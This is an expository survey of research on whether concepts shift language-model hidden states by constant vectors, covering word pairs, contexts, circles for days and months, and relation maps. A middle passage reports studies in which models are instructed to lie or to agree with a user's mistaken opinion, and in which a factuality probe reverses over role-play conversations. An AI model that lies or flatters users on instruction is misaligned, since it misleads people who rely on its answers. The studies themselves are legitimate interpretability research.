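*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) includes context in its model of text. In this model, a context fixes the values of some binary concepts and leaves others open, and the next word fixes all of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, while "king" and "queen" each fix both.

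One of their theorems reverses the log-odds argument, using contexts as the equations and solving for the difference between two output vectors. If the log-odds between words that differ only in gender are the same in all contexts that leave gender open, as they are when concepts are statistically independent, then the output differences are parallel within the subspace that those contexts span. But if men and women are equally likely, the log-odds are 0, and so is the part of each difference that lies in this subspace. The theorem then gives no gender direction, so that direction has to come from contexts that reveal gender.

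In such a context, one of the two words has a probability of 0 in their model of text. Softmax can only approach 0 by making the log-odds ever larger, so the vectors keep growing. Many directions would work, but gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors, converges on the one that separates the contexts by the widest margin. Jiang and colleagues prove that all the output differences for a concept then converge to the same direction. With an extra assumption about the starting values, the offset between the contexts converges to that direction too.

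This proof covers a simplified part of training, with a single pair of contexts that reveal one concept and leave all others open. It applies only to the direction of the offset, not its length, and doesn't show whether offsets agree between different contexts. In simulations with three to seven concepts, average cosines between context offsets were 0.97 to 0.99, which suggests that the directions do agree.

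In LLaMA-2, a real model, the average offset between matching French and Spanish sentences was closer to the output differences for French and Spanish words than to those for most unrelated concepts, although the cosines were lower than in the simulations. The average doesn't show how much the individual offsets vary. The assumption that the next word determines every concept is also unrealistic, since a word like "the" doesn't indicate anyone's gender.

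Liu and colleagues drop that last assumption. They let concepts depend on one another in any way, and require only that the context and the next word together almost determine them. Their main theorem states that

λ(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b

Here A is a fixed matrix, b is a fixed vector, and the bracket lists the log-probability, given the text, of every possible combination of concept values c. With thirty binary concepts, the list would have more than a billion entries.

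For two texts that differ only in one binary concept, most of the list cancels. The probabilities of the concept's two values add up to 1, so the offset reduces to a fixed vector a times the change in the concept's log-odds. This again implies that offsets share a direction but not a length, since texts with stronger evidence, like the long biography, have longer offsets. Their lengths would be constant only if all the texts were equally clear. The result for offsets also becomes accurate only as the text leaves less and less doubt about its concepts, and the log-odds then grow without limit.

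The approximate theorem also requires that the single words used to meet the spanning requirement barely change the probabilities of the concepts, which is hard to reconcile with words like "he" and "she". Liu and colleagues tested the theory on 27 concepts in several families of language models. The offsets lined up with the weights of linear probes for the same concept and much less with those for other concepts. This supports a shared direction but doesn't test whether the offsets have the same length.

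All of these models also assume that each concept has only a few possible values. Lee and colleagues point out that counterfactual pairs don't naturally extend to every feature researchers study, such as one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no obvious opposite.

### Middle layers and sentence embeddings

The log-odds argument applies only to the vector that enters the softmax. Earlier hidden states first pass through more nonlinear layers, so two middle-layer offsets could differ widely and still change the predictions in the same way.

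Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that if a later component reads a concept linearly, the information about that concept lies in the same subspace in all contexts. Parts of each attention head, the component that copies information between tokens, read hidden states through a fixed matrix. If the concept is read with weights w, then texts with the same value of the concept must give the same w·h, where h is the hidden state.

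To test whether a linear output layer matters, Saurez and colleagues replaced it with a non-linear network in a small transformer trained on modular division. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy, while a linear probe on its hidden states reached only about 20 percent. The probe succeeded in some other training runs, so a non-linear output layer allows linear structure but doesn't require it.

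The theorem assumes that something can read the concept linearly, and it fixes only the reading direction w, so it doesn't show that offsets are constant. Hidden states can have the right w·h and differ in every other direction, as the nurse and pilot sentences did. Even in the stronger case where a concept has one direction of its own, Saurez and colleagues let its magnitude vary with the context.

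The log-odds argument can't explain at least one case of near-constant offsets in middle layers. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave language models short lists of facts, such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear." Changing the question from what Alice eats to what Bob eats shifted the hidden state in nearly the same direction for new names, with average cosines of 0.88 to 0.93 to a vector computed from other lists. But this change makes "pear" more likely in this list and a different food more likely in another, so the log-odds of "pear" against "apple" don't change by a constant amount. Zhou proposes that the middle layers encode the position of the relevant fact in the list, and that later layers retrieve its content. This describes the offset well but doesn't prove that training must produce it.

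Many sentence encoders are trained to identify which of several texts belongs with a given one, often by applying softmax to inner products. In that case, the last-layer derivation still applies, with candidate texts in place of words. But it requires that changing "he" to "she" in a text alters the log-odds between any two candidates by an amount that doesn't depend on the rest of the text, and none of the theorems above establishes this.

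Many encoders also scale every embedding to length 1. If u and u + v both have length 1, then u·v must equal −|v|²/2. An exact translation by v therefore requires the embeddings of all the original texts to have the same component along v, however strongly each text expresses the concept.

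## How constant are the offsets inside language models?

At a language model's last layer, we can measure offsets between the output vectors γ(y) of words or between the vectors λ(x) of contexts. Output vectors resemble word2vec's because each word has one vector, regardless of the surrounding text. The translation hypothesis about texts concerns the context vectors. Park and colleagues defined a concept's direction for both kinds of vector but measured offsets directly only for output vectors. Measuring context offsets would have required pairs of prompts that change the model's predictions about only one concept, and such pairs are hard to find.

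### Word pairs in LLaMA-2

Their main model was the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. They collected 641 counterfactual word pairs for 27 concepts, most of which come from the BATS analogy test.

| Kind of concept | Number of concepts | Example | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb forms | 6 | accept, accepted | 200 |
| Plurals, comparatives, superlatives | 3 | album, albums | 91 |
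| Words derived from other words | 6 | begin, beginner | 62 |
| Languages | 4 | April, avril | 138 |
| Size, colour, part, capital, gender | 5 | actor, actress | 80 |
| Possessives, capital letters, rarer synonyms | 3 | bad, terrible | 70 |

Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, since a word that the model splits into several has no output vector of its own. This ruled out "princess", which LLaMA-2 splits into "prin" and "cess". Some of the remaining tokens unavoidably also begin other words. The French word "est", for example, is also the first token of "estuary" and "estrogen", so the same vector is used for all three.

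To test whether a pair's offset agrees with the others, Park and colleagues left that pair out, averaged the offsets of the remaining pairs, and projected the left-out offset onto the average direction. For comparison, they also projected the offsets of 100,000 random word pairs. The true pairs had clearly larger projections for every concept except "thing to part" (bus, seats). This exception makes sense because a bus also has wheels and windows, and the concept doesn't specify which part to choose. They call it the sole exception in the main text, but write of "some concepts, such as" this one in the appendix.

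The test is weaker evidence for a shared direction than it seems. A projection is a length, so it shows how far an offset extends along the shared direction but not how much of it points elsewhere. Random pairs are also a weak baseline. If we project a set of offsets onto their own average direction, the mean projection equals the length of the average offset, which doesn't depend on how the words are matched. Leaving out one pair at a time makes little difference when there are many pairs. The test may therefore detect only the kind of clustering that Fournier and colleagues control for by shuffling pairs. Nine of the 27 concepts are inflections, the type that passed the shuffled-pair control in word2vec, so at least those probably have a shared direction in LLaMA-2.

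### An inner product built from the output vectors

Comparing the directions of different concepts requires an inner product, but training doesn't determine which one to use. Park and colleagues chose one by requiring concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, to be at right angles, and called it a causal inner product. It also let them convert output vectors to context vectors without pairs of prompts.

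Let u be the gender direction among the output vectors and z the language direction. A context offset c that changes only gender must satisfy c·u > 0 and c·z = 0, because these products determine how the log-odds change between words that differ in gender or in language. If gender and language are at right angles under the inner product uᵀMz, where M is a symmetric matrix, then uᵀMz = 0, so c = Mu meets both conditions. With enough independent concepts, every solution has the same direction as Mu and can differ only in length.

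To find M, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary list, its gender tells us almost nothing about its language. Let C be the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how widely they spread in each direction. Under the assumption, the gender and language scores of a random word are uncorrelated. If we take M = C⁻¹, this condition becomes

(C⁻¹u)ᵀ C (C⁻¹z) = uᵀC⁻¹z = 0

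which is the right angle they wanted. Other choices of M would also work, and the paper offers no principle for preferring this one.

For example, suppose the output vectors spread ten times as far along the first coordinate as along the second, so that C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. Let the gender direction be u = (10, 1) and the language direction be (10, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0.98, but their causal inner product is 100/100 − 1/1 = 0. The context offset for gender is C⁻¹u = (0.1, 1). Adding it to a context vector changes the gender log-odds by 1 + 1 = 2 and the language log-odds by 1 − 1 = 0. Adding the gender direction u instead would change them by 101 and 99.

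In LLaMA-2, most of the 27 directions were nearly at right angles to each other under the causal inner product. The exceptions were mainly groups of related concepts, such as the verbs and the languages. The ordinary inner product showed a similar but less clear pattern in LLaMA-2. In Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, only the causal inner product reflected meaning.

Park and colleagues then tested the directions on contexts. The French-to-Spanish direction separated random passages of French Wikipedia from Spanish ones, but the gender direction did not. They also added the gender offset C⁻¹u to the vector for "Long live the". As they increased the offset's strength, "queen" soon replaced "king" as the most likely next word, while the odds of "King" against "king" stayed about the same. When they added the offset to "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely next word became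 "woman", followed by "queen".

Repeating this in 15 contexts added no evidence of constancy, because any fixed vector added at the last layer has the same effect on these log-odds in every context. The experiment shows that the vector affects gender and not capital letters. It does not show whether texts that actually differ in gender have representations that differ by this vector.

### Would random vectors look the same?

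*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, both object that the method covers only concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, which excludes truthfulness. A pair can also express several concepts at once. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender, in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards. Averaging over all the gender pairs, including "actor" and "actress", should dilute the differences unrelated to gender, but 11 pairs may be too few to remove them.

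*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the definitions to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a word names an animal, and tested more than 900 such concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. The theory predicts, for instance, that the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". It also predicts that the members of a set of categories form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent).

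*Intricacies* mainly challenges these two predictions. It found the same right angles and simplexes for invented categories full of unrelated words, and again when random, untrained vectors replaced the model's output vectors. This is partly because random vectors in n dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with cosines that average 0 and typically differ from 0 by only about 1/√n, which is 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. The causal inner product pushes word vectors further towards right angles. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, the causal inner product could make all the word vectors orthogonal, and any invented scheme of categories would then fit the theory.

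Park replied in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique. It had presented joy and sadness as orthogonal when, as opposites, they should have pointed in opposite directions. Park pointed out that its plot contained no estimate of the vector for joy, and calculated a cosine of 0.22 between the joy and sadness vectors. Park also accepted that the original paper had too few baselines, and described new ones. Shuffling the output vectors among the words makes every category random, but the right angles survived, because the words for mammals are also among the words for animals. When Park's group estimated the two categories from separate sets of words, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. The critics welcomed the better controls but remained concerned about what the geometry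 means for steering.

The criticism matters less for constant offsets. If all word vectors were at right angles, (queen − king)·(woman − man) would be 0 and concepts would fail the left-out-pair test, so random vectors can't explain why 26 concepts passed it. They can explain much of the orthogonality between concepts, and perhaps some of the exceptions to it. If "accept", "accepts" and "accepted" have orthogonal vectors of equal length, the offsets from "accept" to the other two have a cosine of 0.5 simply because they start from the same word.

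### One change of context, a thousand words

In a model's middle layers, a word's hidden state depends on the text before it, so researchers can test whether a change of context shifts every word's hidden state in the same way. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, put about 1,000 English words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others, which asked for the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. A word's displacement is its hidden state in one of the five prompts minus its hidden state in the neutral one. In this test, the change of prompt serves as the concept, and its offset is constant if every word has the same displacement.

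Hu and colleagues study 23 models from six families. For four of the models, they report the spread of the displacements at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the layers. They conclude that no single vector captures the displacements.

One of their two measures, the share of variance along the main principal component, can't support that conclusion. The share was only 7 to 15 percent, but principal component analysis subtracts the average displacement before finding directions, so it measures only how the displacements differ from their average. A thousand displacements that were identical except for a little random noise would also have a low share.

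The other measure is the mean squared angle between each displacement and their central direction. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, or typical angles of 38 to 50 degrees. Unrelated displacements would lie at about 90 degrees. For inflected pairs in word2vec, the average cosine of 0.3 between offsets implies an angle of about 56 degrees from their central direction. The displacements therefore agree substantially in direction, more than those of the best word2vec relations, but they are far from constant. Even with the best length chosen for each word, moving along the central direction would typically miss the true displacement by 61 to 76 percent of its length. Some of the agreement may come from the prompts, each of which places every word after the same phrase.

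The displacements differ in length as well, and both their length and direction vary with the words' meanings. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec moved less, relative to the length of the neutral hidden state (rank correlations of −0.22 to −0.32). The displacements of concrete words deviated less from the central direction than those of abstract words (−0.21 to −0.41). To check that the differences between words were more than noise, Hu and colleagues measured which words moved similarly in Qwen2.5-7B and used those similarities to predict the displacements of held-out words in three other models. Even after they subtracted the average displacement, the predictions tended to point in the right direction, while predictions from shuffled similarities did not.

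*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports a stronger dependence on context. For each concept, the researchers computed the direction that most promoted it in each of eight neutral contexts. In early layers these directions were nearly at right angles to one another, and a direction kept only 10 to 40 percent of its alignment when moved to another context. However, these directions are not offsets, because they depend on what the later layers respond to in each context and need not lead towards the hidden state of any real text.

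### The same question later in a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model represents one concept, factuality, as a conversation went on. They gave the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and paired each question with both answers. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No" to tell factual answers from non-factual ones.

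The two answers to a question form a counterfactual pair. The probe's margin, its score for the factual answer minus its score for the other, is w·(h₁ − h₀), where w is the probe's weights and h₁ − h₀ is the pair's offset. "Yes" was the factual answer to half of the questions, so the effect of the word itself should roughly cancel in the average margin. If factuality shifted hidden states by a constant vector, that average would stay the same throughout a conversation.

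After a few messages about it being "opposite day", with examples of reversed answers, the probe scored non-factual answers higher than factual ones. The probe might have been tracking only which answer the model expected to give, so Lampinen and colleagues retrained it with opposite-day examples included. They then replayed two conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it made extravagant claims about chakras. The new probe still scored factual answers higher on general science questions, but it scored non-factual answers higher on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 77.8 percent to 0 on questions about chakras but only from 99 to 95 percent on general questions.

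The reversal also happened when Gemma wrote its own side of the conversation. In a script where two models argued about being conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. Of the smaller Gemma 3 models, the 12-billion-parameter one changed somewhat less and the 4-billion-parameter one changed very little.

The probe stayed fixed throughout, while the hidden states moved relative to it. The offset for factuality may have reversed, which would contradict even the same-direction claim. The direction may instead represent what the model's current character would affirm, and the offset for that concept could stay constant while the factual and non-factual answers swap positions. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, and the science questions fit it, since a character who believes in chakras can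 still know that sound needs a medium. Under either interpretation, a direction that tracks the truth in short prompts may not do so later in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues also found that adding a vector could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. They tested only a few conversations, because each one needed its own set of questions.

Computing the direction separately in each context helps distinguish the two interpretations. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Representations in Motion* for true and false statements, first with an instruction to answer honestly and then with an instruction to lie. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two mean-difference vectors were roughly parallel in the layers where true and false statements first separated. They then diverged, pointing in nearly opposite directions by the late layers. The same happened when the model was told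 to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and with left and right when it had to take another person's viewpoint.

A plausible explanation is that the earlier of these layers represent whether the statement is true, and the late layers represent the answer the model is about to give. The offset for truth could then be the same under both instructions in the earlier layers and reverse in the late ones.

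### From layer to layer

A concept's direction also changes with depth when the prompt stays the same. For 17 concepts in 29 models, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares each concept's mean-difference vector at the start and end of the layers in which the concept takes shape. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.285. Estimates from separate halves of the data at a single layer agreed far better, so sampling error can't account for the change.

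The offsets change gradually from one layer to the next. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), a study of mathematical concepts in four models, the cosine between a concept's vectors in adjacent layers was 0.88 to 0.90. Invented pseudo-concepts drifted just as fast, so the drift seems to be a general property of hidden states. The pattern of similarities among the concepts hardly changed. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports the same for steering directions related to risk, which turn with depth but keep their relations to one another. One direction, built from a risk-taking persona, was more stable, with a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers.

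This drift doesn't count against the translation hypothesis, which concerns one layer at a time. If the layers in between applied a single affine map to every text, an offset that was constant across texts at one layer would also be constant at the later one, even if its direction changed. The mathematics study found something close to this for its concept vectors. It fitted one linear map between two layers on 75 percent of the concepts and used it to predict the rest. Four layers apart, the predictions had cosines of 0.79 to 0.91 with the true vectors, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 when the vectors were assumed not to change. The vectors at both layers came from the same texts, which may inflate these figures. Because of the drift, a vector measured at one layer may be wrong for editing the model at another.

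### Grading the three versions

Offsets tend to share a direction, but the evidence that they always do is weak. They usually agree better than random offsets would, yet they typically sit 40 degrees or more from their average, which is far from parallel. Zhou found much closer agreement, with cosines of about 0.9, but those offsets came from lists of facts in one fixed format.

There is less evidence that offsets have equal lengths, partly because researchers usually compare offsets by their cosine, which ignores length. The words in Hu and colleagues' prompts moved by different amounts. Theory also suggests that lengths differ. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that, like the earlier one about log-probabilities, implies longer offsets for texts with stronger evidence of a concept.

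A concept's offset is not always the same vector in every context, at least for factuality, where an instruction to lie can reverse the average offset in the late layers. For gender or tense, the offset could still be roughly constant within one layer and one kind of text. Testing that requires measuring the offsets between whole texts that differ only in the concept, which neither Park and colleagues' word pairs nor Hu and colleagues' prompts provide.

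## Which concepts need more than a translation?

Some changes of meaning can't be translations in any representation space. One example is "make it one month later". Adding the same vector v twelve times must lead from January back to January, so v must be zero. Even if we allow some error, the best-fitting single vector is the average of the twelve real offsets. Those offsets add up to zero, so their average is also zero, and adding it leaves every text unchanged.

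A change that undoes itself when repeated can't be a single translation. If negating a statement always added the same vector v, negating it twice would add 2v. But if the second negation restores the original meaning, 2v must be zero, so v is zero and negation would change nothing. The same argument applies to swapping a person's gender. In real language, double negation doesn't always restore the exact meaning ("not unhappy" doesn't quite mean "happy"), but the second negation still moves the meaning back toward the original rather than further in the same direction.

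A signed pair of vectors can handle negation. Adding v makes an affirmative statement negative, and subtracting v makes a negative one affirmative. Each change is then an ordinary translation, which is all the translation hypothesis requires. However, the editor has to know whether the text is currently affirmative or negative. For months, the equivalent is twelve different vectors, one for each starting month.

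The other way out is a rotation, which needs no such knowledge. If the months are evenly spaced around a circle, turning the plane by 30 degrees moves every month to the next one, and twelve turns make a full circle. A turn of 180 degrees undoes itself, so it could represent negation. With January at (1, 0) and April at (0, 1), the offset from January to February is (−0.13, 0.50) and the offset from April to May is (−0.50, −0.13). These offsets are at right angles, but one matrix produces both:

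(x, y) → (0.87x − 0.50y, 0.50x + 0.87y)

### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange days and months in calendar order around circles in their hidden states. To find the circles, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a long list, and grouped the vectors on the list that pointed in similar directions. They describe the circles as linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, but not in the sense of having a single direction.

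Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" test whether models use the circles. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 10 month questions and 8 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have them without being able to calculate with them.

For the two models that could do the task, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe that maps the hidden state at "Monday" to a point on a circle. They then replaced that point with the point for another day and set the rest of the hidden state to its average over all the prompts, which removed any other trace of Monday. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and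 the answer depended mainly on the angle.

The experiment shows that these models read the day from the circle, but not that they find the answer by rotating the circle, and at least one similar model doesn't. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the hidden state from such a question into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to output the sum and never output a month. The sum forms around layer 18, but a circle of months doesn't reliably appear at that position in the text until layers 22 to 25. The model does represent the sum on several circles, but their periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal numbers rather than months.

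### Seven points or a continuous ring?

If the weekdays form a true ring, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also be meaningful. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers along a fitted curve instead of a straight line, and reports that distances along the curve match distances between the model's output distributions.

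Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. When they moved a hidden state around the circle at a constant speed in layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed abruptly between days. It changed smoothly only when they steered at layer 28, near the end of the model, as the earlier work had.

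They also tested whether the ring encodes the time of day. Clock times shifted the vectors towards neighbouring days by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" shifted them by a similar amount. Moving a hidden state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for a train by about a minute at most. Moving it the same distance along the direction from early to late times, which is nearly at right angles to the ring, changed the prediction by one to two hours. A straight direction therefore controls the time of day better than the ring does.

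Their test on ordinary web text bears most directly on the translation hypothesis. They took excerpts of 16 tokens that ended in a weekday, and replaced the weekday with each of the other six. The vectors for any one day were widely scattered across excerpts, by 0.65 times the radius of the ring, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. But most of this scatter was common to all seven days. After the researchers subtracted each excerpt's average over the seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23. In other words, the hidden state for context c and day d is roughly a sum of two parts:

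h(c, d) ≈ a(c) + b(d)

Replacing Monday with Tuesday then adds b(Tuesday) − b(Monday) in every context. If the leftover errors for the two days are unrelated, this fixed vector differs from the true offset by about 0.33 radii, or a little over a third of the offset's length. That is smaller than the 61 to 76 percent errors for the middle-layer displacements in the previous section, but the weekday figure counts only errors within the plane of the ring. Some contexts also made the ring larger or smaller, which changes the length of the offsets. The change from Monday to Tuesday is therefore fairly close to a translation, even though "the next day" can't be one.

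### Does negation rotate a sentence embedding?

Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, propose modeling changes to whole sentences as rotations. They used GPT-4.5 to write sentence pairs for three changes: negating a statement, making it conditional and making it more polite. Each change had 1,000 pairs in each of seven languages (English, Spanish, Japanese, Tamil, Thai, Arabic and Zulu). Three encoders turned the sentences into embeddings of length 1, which lie on the surface of a sphere.

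Let n be the embedding of the original sentence, v the embedding of the changed one, and θ the angle between them. The shortest path from n to v on the sphere sets off in the direction

t = θ · (v − cos θ n) / |v − cos θ n|

where the length of t records how far to go. Paths that start at different points are hard to compare, so a map R(n) first turns the sphere until n sits at a fixed reference point, and takes t with it. Averaging the turned vectors over all training pairs gives one vector, p. For a new sentence with embedding m, the method turns p back to m, which gives R(m)ᵀp, and moves m through an angle of |p| in that direction.

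The result is closer to a translation than the word "rotation" suggests. Both versions of R(n) that Freenor and Alvarez recommend act only within the plane that contains n and the reference point (1, 0, …, 0), and leave every direction perpendicular to that plane unchanged. An embedding of 1,024 numbers usually has only a small part of its length in the first number, and t is already perpendicular to n, so R(n) changes little more than the first number in t. Turning p back to m mostly removes the part of p that points along m, as any step along the sphere must. The procedure is therefore close to adding one fixed vector to every embedding and rescaling to length 1. The repetition argument also holds here, because applying "negate" twice moves a sentence further away instead of bringing it back.

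They scored each method by the average cosine between the predicted embedding and the true one. When they learned a change in one language and tested it on all seven, their method averaged 0.79 for negation, 0.78 for conditionals and 0.76 for politeness. They compared it with two baselines, a mean difference computed along the surface of the sphere and Procrustes alignment, which fits a single rotation to all the sentences at once.

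| Method | English grammatical pairs (BLiMP) | English meaning pairs (SICK) | Between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their method | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Mean difference on the sphere | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72–0.91 |
| One rotation for all sentences | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25–0.62 |

Freenor and Alvarez's method and the mean difference score almost the same, as we would expect if both nearly add a fixed vector. The table doesn't support their conclusion that methods that respect the sphere beat linear ones. A single rotation also keeps every point on the sphere, and it did worst outside the grammatical pairs. None of the three methods is a plain offset, so the study leaves open whether adding v without spherical geometry would do as well. Elsewhere, the paper gives its own method scores of 0.62 to 0.74 on SICK, which don't match the 0.84 in this comparison.

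The high scores are also hard to interpret because neither baseline measures how the unedited sentence would score. Two sentences that differ by one word can have very similar embeddings. If the original sentence already had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its target, an edit that raised it to 0.97 would remove only 40 percent of the squared distance between them.

Unit length alone gives little reason to prefer rotations. A rotation can take any point on a sphere to any other, so finding one for each pair is unsurprising. Under the hypothesis, the same rotation should work for every pair, but the single rotation worked poorly between languages. Adding an offset usually moves an embedding off the sphere, but this doesn't affect the cosine score, which ignores length, and rescaling puts the embedding back.

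### Relations that need a matrix

A translation keeps all distances the same, so it can't map two different points to the same point. Many relations require this because they give different subjects the same object. France and Germany are both in Europe, but if their vectors s₁ and s₂ differ, then s₁ + b and s₂ + b differ by the same amount. An affine map Ws + b can merge them because the matrix W can send s₁ − s₂ to zero while keeping the difference between France and Japan.

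In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested such maps on 47 relations, such as the instrument a musician plays or the colour of a fruit. For the subject "Miles Davis" and the object "trumpet", s is the hidden state at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and the output is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the object. They estimated W by measuring how small changes to s affect the output and averaging over eight examples, rather than by training it. They then multiplied W by a constant, because the raw estimate understated how much the output changes.

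In the main model, GPT-J, the map's top prediction matched the model's own for more than 60 percent of subjects in almost half of the relations. A translation-only baseline, s + b, where b is the average difference between output and input, matched it less often in every category of relation. However, this baseline is at a disadvantage whatever the relation, because the input and output come from different layers. Directions rotate as hidden states pass through a model, so s + b would probably need a matrix just to convert between layers.

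Some relations don't fit an affine map either. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6 percent of the time. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports the same spread in OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5 percent for a country's capital to 7.5 percent for a person's father.

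Rohweder and colleagues could predict much of this spread without using the relation. They estimated what the model was likely to produce about each subject after the neutral words "is known for", and checked how highly this ranked the answer to the actual question. Over 28 relations, the ranking correlated at 0.74 with the accuracy of the affine map. An affine map therefore seems to work when the subject's vector already contains the answer prominently. The number of possible answers also matters. The map for a first name's gender did better than predicted, since there are only two possible answers, while the maps for fathers, mothers and chief executives, with hundreds of possible answers, did worse than predicted.

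Needing a matrix to read a relation doesn't mean needing one to change it. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, Hernandez and colleagues worked backwards from the output. With o for the output that leads to "trumpet", o′ for the one that leads to "guitar", and W⁺ for an approximate inverse of W, they added

Δs = W⁺(o′ − o)

This formula doesn't include the subject's own vector, so if all trumpeters had the same o and all guitarists the same o′, one fixed vector would turn any trumpeter into a guitarist. For almost all relations, the edits succeeded more often than the map correctly predicted the model's answers. However, an edit only had to make the first token of the new object the model's top prediction to count as a success.

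### Hierarchies and categories

Osaka is part of Japan, which is part of Eastern Asia, which is part of Asia. A single "is part of" vector can't represent these steps, because adding it to the different vectors for Osaka and Tokyo would give different results, and both should give Japan. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate affine map for each level of the hierarchy in each of five domains: places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. It tested the maps on branches left out of training. For example, maps fitted on the other continents were tested on Asia and Africa.

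By running each map backwards, they obtained a vector for every parent, such as "part of France". In Llama 3.1 8B, these vectors identified the correct parent for 52 to 93 percent of items, depending on the domain. They then edited the hidden state for "Paris" by subtracting the "part of France" vector and adding the "part of Germany" vector. The edit counted as a success if Germany became more likely than France. Averaged over the five domains, edits succeeded 56 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent when they used a mean-difference vector, the difference between the average vectors of the two parents' members. Moving an item to a different parent therefore takes only a fixed direction, but here the simplest estimate of that direction worked badly. Maps from one domain could often still identify parents in another, but edits based on them succeeded much less often.

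Categories without a natural order have a simpler structure, at least in theory. In their work on categorical concepts, Park and colleagues require that adding the vector for "animal", ℓ, makes all animal words more likely without favouring any over the others. At the last layer, adding ℓ changes the log-odds of "dog" against "eagle" by ℓ·(g(dog) − g(eagle)), where g gives the words' output vectors in the coordinates of the causal inner product. This change must be zero for every pair of animal words, so they must all have the same inner product with ℓ. Subtracting the vector for "mammal" from the vector for "bird" then gives a vector that represents the change from mammal to bird.

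When a concept's k values lie at the corners of a simplex, k − 1 vectors are enough to change any value into any other. Mammals, birds, reptiles and fish form a tetrahedron, and the vector from mammal to fish is the sum of the vectors from mammal to bird and from bird to fish. Random vectors also form simplexes, as the critics in the previous section showed, but these sums don't depend on the shape and work equally well for weekdays on a circle. The shape matters for an operation like "the next one", which can be represented as a rotation in two dimensions when the values lie on a circle.

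*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) objects that Park and colleagues define a category only by its members and ignore the attributes those members share. It treats a concept as a region in which a vector passes several thresholds at once, so a bird might be anything that scores high enough on having feathers, laying eggs and flying. If that is right, adding a fixed vector is an awkward way to turn something into a bird, because the distance to the edge of the region depends on the starting point. A vector long enough to move a stone into the region would move a bat much too far.

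The table lists the simplest map that could represent each kind of change. Real models fit these maps only approximately and may compute the change in some other way, as Llama does with months.

| Kind of change | Example | Simplest map |
|---|---|---|
| From one known value to the other | affirmative to negative | One vector, with its sign reversed for the way back |
| Swap, whatever the current value | negate any statement | A half-turn or a reflection |
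| Between two named values out of many | Monday to Tuesday, mammal to bird | One vector for each pair, built from k − 1 vectors for k values |
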